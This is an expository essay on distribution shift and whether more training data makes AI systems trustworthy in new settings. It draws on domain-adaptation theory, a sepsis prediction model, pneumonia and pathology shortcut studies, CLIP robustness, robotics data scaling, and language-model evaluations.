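Training data from elsewhere is obviously worth something, even though the basic bound gives it no credit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

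$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the error of rule *h* in the new setting, and ε_old(h) is its error in the training setting. The term ½*d* measures the distance between the settings. It is the largest difference, for any pair of rules on the list, between how often they disagree in the training setting and how often they disagree in the new one. The term λ is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single rule on the list achieves.

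To prove the bound, let *h\** be the best joint rule. Whenever *h* is wrong in the new setting, either *h\** is also wrong or the two rules disagree. So in the new setting, the error of *h* is at most the error of *h\** plus the rate at which they disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, the rules can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these limits gives the bound, where λ is the sum of *h\**'s errors in the two settings.

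More data from the old setting lets the developer find a rule with a lower ε_old, the first term. It doesn't change the other two terms, which depend on the two settings and the list of rules. The distance and λ are the same for a hospital with five million old scans as for one with five thousand, if both are moving a model between the same two settings.

The distance can be estimated without knowing any right answers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a program to tell old inputs from new ones. The easier this is, the further apart the settings are. They tested the measure on Amazon reviews, which a model had to sort into positive and negative. A model trained on reviews of another kind of product made more errors on clothing reviews the further that product was from clothing by this measure.

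Estimating λ requires labelled cases from the new setting, and anyone with enough of those could train or test on them instead. But λ can't be ignored. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a model may fail to adapt even when the distance is zero. In the blood pressure example, the patients are the same as before, so comparing inputs would reveal no difference, but some of the right answers have changed.

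Ben-David and colleagues also asked how a developer should weigh a large old dataset against a small new one. With values chosen to resemble the review data, they found that once the developer has more than about 3,130 labelled cases from the new setting, the bound is lowest when the developer ignores the old data, even an infinite amount of it. Past that point, the old data adds more error by fitting the rule to the wrong setting than it removes by reducing random error. The exact number applies to simple models that count words. Developers of large networks often do well by first training on a huge general dataset and then adjusting the model on a few hundred cases from the new task, which this calculation doesn't cover.

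### The two hospitals

A small example shows how more data can fail to help. Suppose half of the patients at each of two hospitals have a disease, and a model can use two signs on each scan to diagnose it. The *stable sign* is a shadow that the disease itself causes, and it agrees with the diagnosis 85% of the time at both hospitals. The other sign is a mark that a portable scanner leaves on the image. The training hospital uses that scanner mostly for its sickest patients, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time there. The new hospital uses the scanner for patients regardless of how sick they are, so the mark agrees only 50% of the time there, which is no better than chance. The mark is a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the new setting.

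| Rule | Error in training hospital | Error in new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 5% | 50% |
| Follow the stable sign | 15% | 15% |

If the two signs go wrong independently, the best possible rule in the training hospital is to follow the shortcut every time, even when the stable sign disagrees. Learning this takes very little data. In 300 examples, the shortcut will be wrong about 15 times and the stable sign about 45, and the chance that the sample ranks them in the wrong order is well under one in 1,000.

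With a billion more examples, the developer would still choose the shortcut, and by the basic bound could be 95% sure of its error in the training hospital to within 0.005 percentage points. In the new hospital, the model would still be wrong half the time. Choosing between the two rules by coin toss, with no data, would have given an expected error of 32.5% there, so the training experience made things worse. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) cites work by Sanyal and colleagues in which mislabelled examples and irrelevant features had the same effect, so that more data improved results on familiar cases but worsened them on shifted ones.

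The bound for a new setting holds here but is not much help. The best joint rule is the stable sign, which has an error of 15% in each hospital, so λ is 30%. The two rules disagree on 18.5% of patients in the training hospital and 50% in the new one, so ½*d* is the difference, 31.5%. For the shortcut, the bound is 5% + 31.5% + 30% = 66.5%, and the actual error is 50%. For the stable sign, the bound is 76.5%, and the actual error is 15%. A developer who chose the rule with the lower bound would therefore choose the shortcut, which does worse in the new hospital, because the two bounds differ only in the training error.

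### When the training data leaves a tie

In the two-hospital example, every well-trained model would make the same mistake, because the shortcut is the best rule in training. Suppose instead both signs agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time in the training hospital. A model could follow either sign and get the same test score, and which one it followed might depend on the random numbers it started with.

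D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call it *underspecification* when a training procedure could return many different models that score equally well on held-out tests but behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, in which early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, where β is how fast infected people pass on the disease and *D* is how many days they stay infectious. (These symbols are unrelated to the ones in the scaling law.) If cases are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with *D* at 10 days, or 0.7 with *D* at 2 days. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and between 4% and 5% in the second. Researchers couldn't tell the two apart even with perfect case counts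 from the first weeks, but they could with a small study of how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar ties in real systems. They trained 50 image-recognition networks on the same ImageNet pictures with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting numbers and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images, the networks averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images did not predict its score on the pixelated ones.

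They also tested a larger network that had first learned from another collection of 300 million images. It identified about 56% of the pixelated images correctly, so more experience probably helped, though the network's size may account for part of the gain. But among 30 versions of it, scores on images with altered contrast still varied about 20 times as much as scores on ordinary ones.

The same thing happened with medical data. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure in the eye, all about equally accurate for British people. A score's accuracy in that group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in people of other backgrounds (0.135). In all these cases, comparing training sets and test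 scores would have given a buyer no reason to prefer one version to another.

### What would rescue the inference

Theory gives fairly clear conditions under which training experience carries over to a new setting. One is overlap, which means that the training data include the kinds of cases found in the new setting. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes results for settings where p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, is the same in training and in the new setting. A developer can then give more weight to the training cases that are more common in the new setting, and the remaining error depends on how different the settings are, how complex the rules are and how many training examples there were. Suppose children make up 1% of a training set but half of the patients at a new hospital. A set of 10,000 scans includes only 100 children, while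 a set of ten million includes 100,000, which is plenty to learn from. This is the strongest form of the argument from experience, and it is why Hinton's point about the rare disease has force, but a larger collection helps only if it includes some children.

Training on data from varied sources also helps. Suppose the developer in the two-hospital example had mixed in scans from a second hospital where the scanner mark had no predictive value. Once these made up more than 22% of the data, the shortcut would have been wrong more often than the stable sign, and the model would have learned to use the stable sign instead. A few hundred scans from the second hospital could have been enough, provided that the developer kept the mixture balanced, whereas a billion from the first could not. However, a network that can detect the hospital from the image may learn to use the shortcut in one hospital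 and the stable sign in the other, and it might then use either in a third.

Greater variety also has limits in practice. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trained small models to continue simple numerical patterns. Those trained on numbers between −5 and 5 stayed accurate over a much wider range than those trained on numbers between −1 and 1. But models trained the same way on numbers between −100 and 100 made large errors even within that range, perhaps because such large values made training harder.

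More of the same data can also be enough if the stable sign predicts better even in training but is harder to learn. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a test on handwritten digits with misleading colours. With 500 training examples, an ordinary model scored 13 points lower on shifted data than one that saw the digits in grey. With 2,000 examples, the gap was 3 points.

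The remaining condition is a stable causal structure. Seldin points out that boxers rarely wear glasses, so boxing reliably predicts good eyesight. But boxing lessons don't improve anyone's eyesight, and the prediction would fail at a gym that offered free classes to people with poor vision. The shadow on the scan is a safer sign than the scanner mark because the disease produces it, and the disease works the same way in both hospitals. But we know this from physiology. In the training data from one hospital, both signs go with the diagnosis, and the data doesn't show which of them will continue to do so.

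David Hume raised a similar problem in the eighteenth century. He argued that past observations can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because any argument from past experience already assumes that it will. Learning theory likewise assumes that training examples and new cases come from the same distribution. The guarantee depends on that assumption, and no number of training examples can establish it. Bertrand Russell's example was a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck, on the morning when it has the most evidence that it will be fed.

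Hume's problem applies to doctors and sunrises as much as to software, so it is no special reason to distrust AI. Distribution shift is a narrower problem, and people can often address it because they know what has changed. Staff at the new hospital can see that the hospital uses its scanners differently, and they can check the model on their own patients. In the example, fifty diagnosed cases would be enough to reveal the problem, since the model would get about 25 wrong instead of the two or three expected from its training results.

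## What happens when well-trained systems meet changed conditions?

The two hospitals and their scanner mark were an invented example, but researchers have often compared real systems' accuracy in the setting that supplied their training data with their accuracy in a different one. Accuracy usually drops in the new setting, though the size of the drop varies a lot. Some kinds of training data reduce it far more than others.

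### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient is developing sepsis, so hospitals want software that warns them. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems. A doctor who saw 20 patients every working day would need over 80 years to see that many.

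Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. With the alert threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. A warning could have most helped the patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of them.

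The change of hospital may not explain all of this. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed to a difference in definitions. Epic had counted the patients whom hospitals billed as sepsis cases, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after staff had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a less useful question. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this shortcut predicted Epic's version of sepsis well but couldn't help the model warn a doctor who suspected nothing.

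The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied by hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUC for each hospital. At the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of patients, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, little better than the 0.5 expected from chance. At two where 4% to 5% of patients had sepsis, it was 0.72.

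Patel and colleagues combined the published tests of Epic's sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported. Epic's other models varied in how closely their outside results matched the company's own. Its index for predicting which patients will deteriorate averaged 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's, while its index for end-of-life care averaged 0.76, compared with 0.89. Epic built all of these models, so its general experience was no guide to which ones would perform as well in outside tests. Epic stores more than 325 million patient records, but it trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals.

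In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients before they start using it. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had done this. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed the earlier problems with definitions, and no site tested the new version without local retraining, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from local data.

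The sites still differed after retraining. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's setting. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters from their own hospitals in Massachusetts, considerably fewer than Epic had used for the first. They then ran it for almost six months without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition they had used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other common definitions. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were probably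 easy to tell apart from sepsis cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should look at figures for patients like these.

Local testing has changed practice slowly. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

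An experiment with chest X-rays came closer to isolating the effect of the hospital, which researchers had little chance to do with the sepsis model. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

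The higher figure was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of NIH's. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the images for pneumonia, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. Tested on each hospital separately, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained on only one hospital's images scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. The extra images therefore made almost no difference to how well the network found pneumonia within either hospital, and the high combined score probably came from recognising which hospital an image was from.

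A network that the researchers trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians put a small metal marker in the corner of the picture, and its style differs between hospitals, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they went back and looked at the images.

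Zech and colleagues then tested directly whether this shortcut was harmful. They built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
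| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from the training hospitals. With unequal rates, its held-out score rose but its score in Indiana fell. All five networks had the same number of training examples, and a buyer who chose the one with the best held-out score would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

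The same study offers weak evidence that more varied training data helps. In Indiana, the network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815, while those trained on data from one scored 0.725 and 0.756. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

### Larger models, same shortcut

Those networks are small by today's standards. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, now have *foundation models*, which learn general features from up to millions of unlabelled slides before developers adapt them to particular tasks. If training experience alone removed the hospital shortcut, these models should not rely on it.

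More training experience isn't a sound reason to trust an AI system in a new task. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models and found that their internal representations revealed an image's hospital of origin more accurately than its cancer type. When programs built on these models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with others from the same hospital.

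More data does seem to help, though. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduced PathoROB, a standard test of how far biology outweighs such differences in a model's representations. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB, with none fully robust, and that models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). But the developers with the most slides also tend to build the largest models and collect from the most hospitals, so the higher scores may be due to those factors rather than the number of slides.

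*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tests whether a model places each image closer to the same kind of tissue from other hospitals or to a different kind of tissue from the same hospital. If the second is closer, the hospital affects the image's placement more than the tissue type does. On 20,400 images of lymph node tissue, this happened for 13% of images with the best of 20 models and for 99% with the worst. Yet simple classifiers using either model could tell tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy or better, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have distinguished the two models.

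Grisi and colleagues also included a network trained on everyday pictures instead of tissue. It was slightly worse at recognising tumours than all 20 specialised models, but for a typical image, the hospital had less influence on it than on 11 of them. Those 11 had learned more about both tissue and hospitals from their slides.

Developers can reduce the problem without starting again. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a short extra round of training to make them ignore differences in scanners and stains. The models' average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before the extra training, one model, Phikon-v2, grouped lymph node images by hospital and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards, it grouped them by whether they contained cancer and not by hospital, even though none of the five hospitals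 in that test had contributed images to the extra training. Filiot and colleagues work for the company that released the adjusted models, but the test is public and anyone can repeat it on the two models they published.

### Retaking the ImageNet test

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, but computer vision researchers have tested what happens when as little as possible changes. By 2019 developers had been comparing their models on the same ImageNet test images for years, and some people suspected that they had gradually tuned the models to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test, following the original procedure as closely as they could and taking pictures from the same photo-sharing site. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

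However, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, and each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than one extra point on the new one. If tuning to the old pictures had caused the drop, the models with the best old scores should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new pictures were a little harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to how the first team had chosen its pictures. To match the difficulty of the old test, that team had selected pictures by the share of human workers who agreed with the label. But it had asked only a few workers about each picture, so some pictures seemed clearer than they were. This accidental difference between the tests accounted for about eight of the 11.7 points by which accuracy had dropped on average,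 leaving about 3.6 unexplained.

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested much larger changes in conditions. Their models use a phone's magnetic sensor to work out where someone is walking in an old German silver mine. Splitting the recordings at random into training and test data overstated performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 compared with a test on a phone that was not in the training data, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person. One reason is that overlapping stretches of the same walk ended up in both the training and test data when the recordings were split at random.

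The researchers returned 34 months later with a newer phone and a person whose walks were not in the training data. They tested models from 299 training runs of one design, without updating any of them. In 95% of the runs, precision was at least 0.39, more than 16 times what guessing would achieve. Much of what the models had learned was still valid, but a visitor relying on them to find their way would need higher precision.

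### When a better score carries over

The stable order of the ImageNet models supports the argument from experience, and similar stability appears outside ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of many models in a familiar setting against their accuracy in a new one. The new settings included satellite pictures from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. In most cases, once the researchers had rescaled the axes, the points lay close to a straight line. Models with different designs and different amounts of training data fell on the same line.

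This supports the weakest of the three meanings of trust, that a better-trained system will do better than a less trained one, but not the claim that either is good enough. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% in the old setting and 50%, 57% and 64% in the new one. The points form a perfect line and the order is unchanged, but the best model's error rate has risen from 10% to 36%. The correlation doesn't reflect that rise because it measures how close the points are to a line, not how high the scores are.

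In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained four models for self-driving cars to predict where road users will move next, using about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes. When they chose the test scenes at random, the error in predicted end positions was within about 1% of its value on familiar scenes. They then held out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that had no bearing on what the self-driving car should do, and deleted those road users from the test. The error rose by 21% to 27%, although the deletions should make no difference to a model that relies on the right information. The four models kept the same ranking, so results on the familiar scenes would still have been a sound basis for choosing between them, but would have led to underestimates of their error in the new scenes.

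Accuracy in the original conditions doesn't always predict accuracy in new ones. One exception Miller and colleagues found was tissue images from a new hospital, where models with similar accuracy in the old hospitals differed widely. Measurements by Grisi and colleagues suggest a reason. Models that recognise tumours equally well can still differ greatly in how much the hospital influences them, and a test in the old hospitals doesn't reveal this difference.

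In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues showed that the models with the best scores in the old setting can be among the worst in the new one. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models they compared. The same thing happened in the pneumonia experiment when the two hospitals had very different rates of disease. Roughly, scores in the two settings rise together when models improve mainly by learning things that are true in both. When models improve by relying more on a shortcut, a higher score in the old setting is a sign that they will do worse in the new one.

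### What made CLIP robust

For years, almost every ImageNet model stayed near the same line, and developers who wanted better results on unusual pictures had to raise the ordinary score. CLIP was the first prominent model to get well above that line. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet instead of pictures that people had sorted into ImageNet's categories.

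Radford and colleagues compared CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's own examples, with a standard network that had. Both scored 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test. On sketches of the same objects, the standard network scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, the standard network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. On a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test, CLIP's score fell by about 6 points, half as much as the standard network's.

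This is probably the best single result for Hinton's side. But CLIP had many more training examples than the standard network, more varied ones, captions instead of category labels, and a different training method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They collected the original captions for several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures and trained models on them the way OpenAI had trained CLIP. These models were hardly more robust than ordinary ones. CLIP's gain in robustness came mainly from the greater variety of its training pictures, and the other differences, including the number of examples, contributed little or nothing.

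Adding more sources of training data doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public collections of captioned pictures and on mixtures of them. Each collection made models robust to some changes and not to others. Models trained on a mix of two collections were usually less robust than those trained on the better one alone and more robust than those trained on the weaker one, so adding a weaker collection diluted the benefit of the best.

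Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP can handle unfamiliar kinds of picture or had already seen most kinds in training. They removed drawings, paintings and other stylised images from a large web collection and trained CLIP models on the remaining photographs. These models lost much of CLIP's advantage on stylised images. So sketches, which are common on the internet, were mostly not a new task for the original CLIP. This makes its robustness less impressive as a scientific result, but that doesn't matter to a user who needs a model that can recognise sketches. A very large and varied training collection is useful because it leaves fewer things that are new to the model.

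### Which extra data helps

If the benefit of training comes from having seen similar cases, the relevant count is the number of similar examples, not the total. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or aircraft, appeared in five collections of training data. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models on each concept.

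The models did better on concepts that had appeared more often, but they needed ten times as many examples for each similar gain in performance. Going from 100 pictures of a rare bird to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new pictures.

Hinton's rare-disease example fits this pattern. A collection ten times as large will have about ten times as many patients with the disease, which raises performance by one more step of the same size. A few thousand extra records could produce the same improvement if the developer instead gets them from hospitals that specialise in the disease. The pattern supports Hinton in one respect, since performance on a concept did keep rising with experience of that concept.

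The clearest experiment on what training data to collect comes from robotics, because researchers there make their own. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations of people doing tasks such as pouring water, and trained robot arms to imitate them. They varied the number of rooms, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations with each, then tested the robots more than 15,000 times in new rooms with new objects.

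The robots' success in new places rose steadily with the number of different rooms and objects used in training. Extra demonstrations in the same room with the same object helped at first but soon made almost no difference. Four people spent one afternoon collecting demonstrations in many different places, and the resulting robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new rooms with new objects. A robot trained on a month of demonstrations from one laboratory kitchen would have had far more training data but probably would have worked less well in new places.

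The company Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern with a harder job in *π0.5: A Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025). Its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, and they did better when the training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well as one that had also trained in the test homes, so being in a new home made little difference for these tasks. But these were all ordinary homes, so the result is little evidence of how the robots would do in a hospital or a workshop.

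Making the training examples harder is another popular idea, but a benchmark by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, suggests that it helps less than one might hope. They tested models that predict how physical systems such as waves and turbulent fluids develop. Each model sees five snapshots of a simulation and predicts the next ten. The researchers varied how much the system changes between snapshots and how complicated its starting state is, with five levels of each. The training data covered only three of the 25 combinations: slow and simple, medium and medium, and fast and complex.

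They then prepared three training sets of equal size, one with mostly simple cases, one with equal shares of simple and complex cases, and one with mostly complex cases. Moving from the simple to the complex set reduced the average error on familiar combinations from 0.240 to 0.224. On systems that changed more slowly or quickly than any in training, the error fell less, from 0.436 to 0.424. Compared with the equal mix, the complex set made predictions up to 9.5% more accurate for some fast, complex cases but about 8% less accurate for some slow, simple ones.

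The relative gap on unfamiliar speeds was slightly wider with the complex set. The models' errors at those speeds averaged 5.0 times their errors on familiar cases, compared with 4.3 times with the simple set. A few kinds of system account for much of this gap. With the equal mix, the average was 4.8 times but the median was only 1.9, and predictions for waves were about nine times worse.

Earlier training on other physics data did not reliably improve how models performed on new simulations. Chu and colleagues compared models that had this training with models of the same size and design that had started from scratch, across 40 combinations of design and physical system. The models with earlier training did worse in 15 of the 40. For one design, earlier training was associated with 38% lower error on one system and triple the error on another.

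Chu and colleagues conclude that progress will require models that learn more transferable physics, not just larger models or more data. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't show how much a simpler remedy would have helped, such as adding a few hundred examples of the slower and faster systems on which the models did badly. All three training sets drew on the same three combinations in different proportions, and none included those systems.

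## Does more training make language models reliable at tasks they were not tested on?

Chu and colleagues' physics models had learned from a narrow set of simulations, so they had little relevant experience when the speed changed. Language models are a better test of the argument from experience. Their training text covers so many subjects that few tasks are wholly unfamiliar, and people use them every day for tasks nobody has tested them on.

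### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI agents (language models that can also use tools, for instance to search the web or to write and run programs) solved several open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known ones. The Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. In September, OpenAI published a proof that they can. The "dying percolation conjecture" is about a grid whose links are open or closed at random. Above a certain share of open links, the grid contains an endless connected network. The conjecture is that there is no such network at exactly that share.

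No training set contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. So a model can do more than repeat its examples. Training on many fields probably helps, since a proof may combine techniques from fields that few mathematicians know equally well.

But people can believe the proofs without trusting the prover, because both results have formal versions that a computer can check. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they can ignore how the prover learned. Some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, so they could hardly have vouched for the answers themselves.

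Because the checker rejects wrong proofs, a system that wrote 99 of them for every right one would still be extremely useful. The proofs are therefore excellent evidence that the system can produce correct proofs, but very little evidence that it does so reliably. Most tasks, such as medical diagnosis, have no checker that accepts only correct answers.

Physics calculations are closer to ordinary work. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for unpublished problems with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Five agents attempted 50 of these problems without hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models that anyone can download solved 27 and 21. The researchers first marked several more of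 Astra's answers as wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions and confirmed that those answers were correct.

This strongly supports Hinton's side. The problems came from 11 areas of physics, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from published papers, but the agents did about as well without web search, so they had evidently memorised a large part of the literature.

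Each agent had only one run. Some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the researchers can't rule out that a few answers had leaked. The problems were also fairly close to published work, since many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed part of it. One problem used a four-dimensional spacetime where the paper had used a five-dimensional one, and Gemini and one of the downloadable models applied the published formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Opus took its starting values from a related paper instead of from the question, a mistake it avoided when it couldn't search the web. Astra got both problems right. All five models had presumably learned from enormous amounts of text, so a physicist who knew only that could not have predicted whether to expect 49 correct answers or 21.

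Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which came out nearly a decade ago and which models have learned a lot about, and on its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier at that setting, where top human players win about 95% of runs, compared with 85% in the original. Even so, Astra's skill clearly did not depend only on training on text about the older game.

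Success on one task is weaker evidence of ability on tasks of a different kind. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience and conversations rather than measurements, that agents are poor at choosing which physics problem to work on, and at switching to a related problem when the first turns out to be too hard. A human physicist who could do all 50 calculations would almost certainly have a good sense of which were worth doing, because people pick up both skills over the same years of research. A model can have one skill without the other, so if the report is right, readers should be careful about inferring good judgment from the other results.

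### Easy questions and confident errors

A model's success on hard problems would be reassuring if it meant the model could also be relied on for easier ones, as it mostly does with people. Someone who can solve differential equations rarely gets a simple sum wrong.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) gave successive models from three families questions of graded difficulty in areas such as addition, anagrams and geography. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question. The larger models, and those that developers had trained further on human feedback, were correct more often overall. But they still made mistakes on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which a user could safely rely on the answers. Newer models were also less likely than older ones to avoid a question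 and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, so its error rates are out of date. The larger models did get more questions right, so "reliable" in the study's title means predictable rather than accurate. The newer models were larger than the older ones, and developers had also trained them to be helpful, which probably discouraged them from declining to answer. That training may explain more of the drop in avoidance than size does.

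*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model trained on a great deal of text can still be confidently wrong. Its main example is birthdays. A model can learn spelling rules from any text because the same patterns appear everywhere, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it can only know the date if it appeared in the training text.

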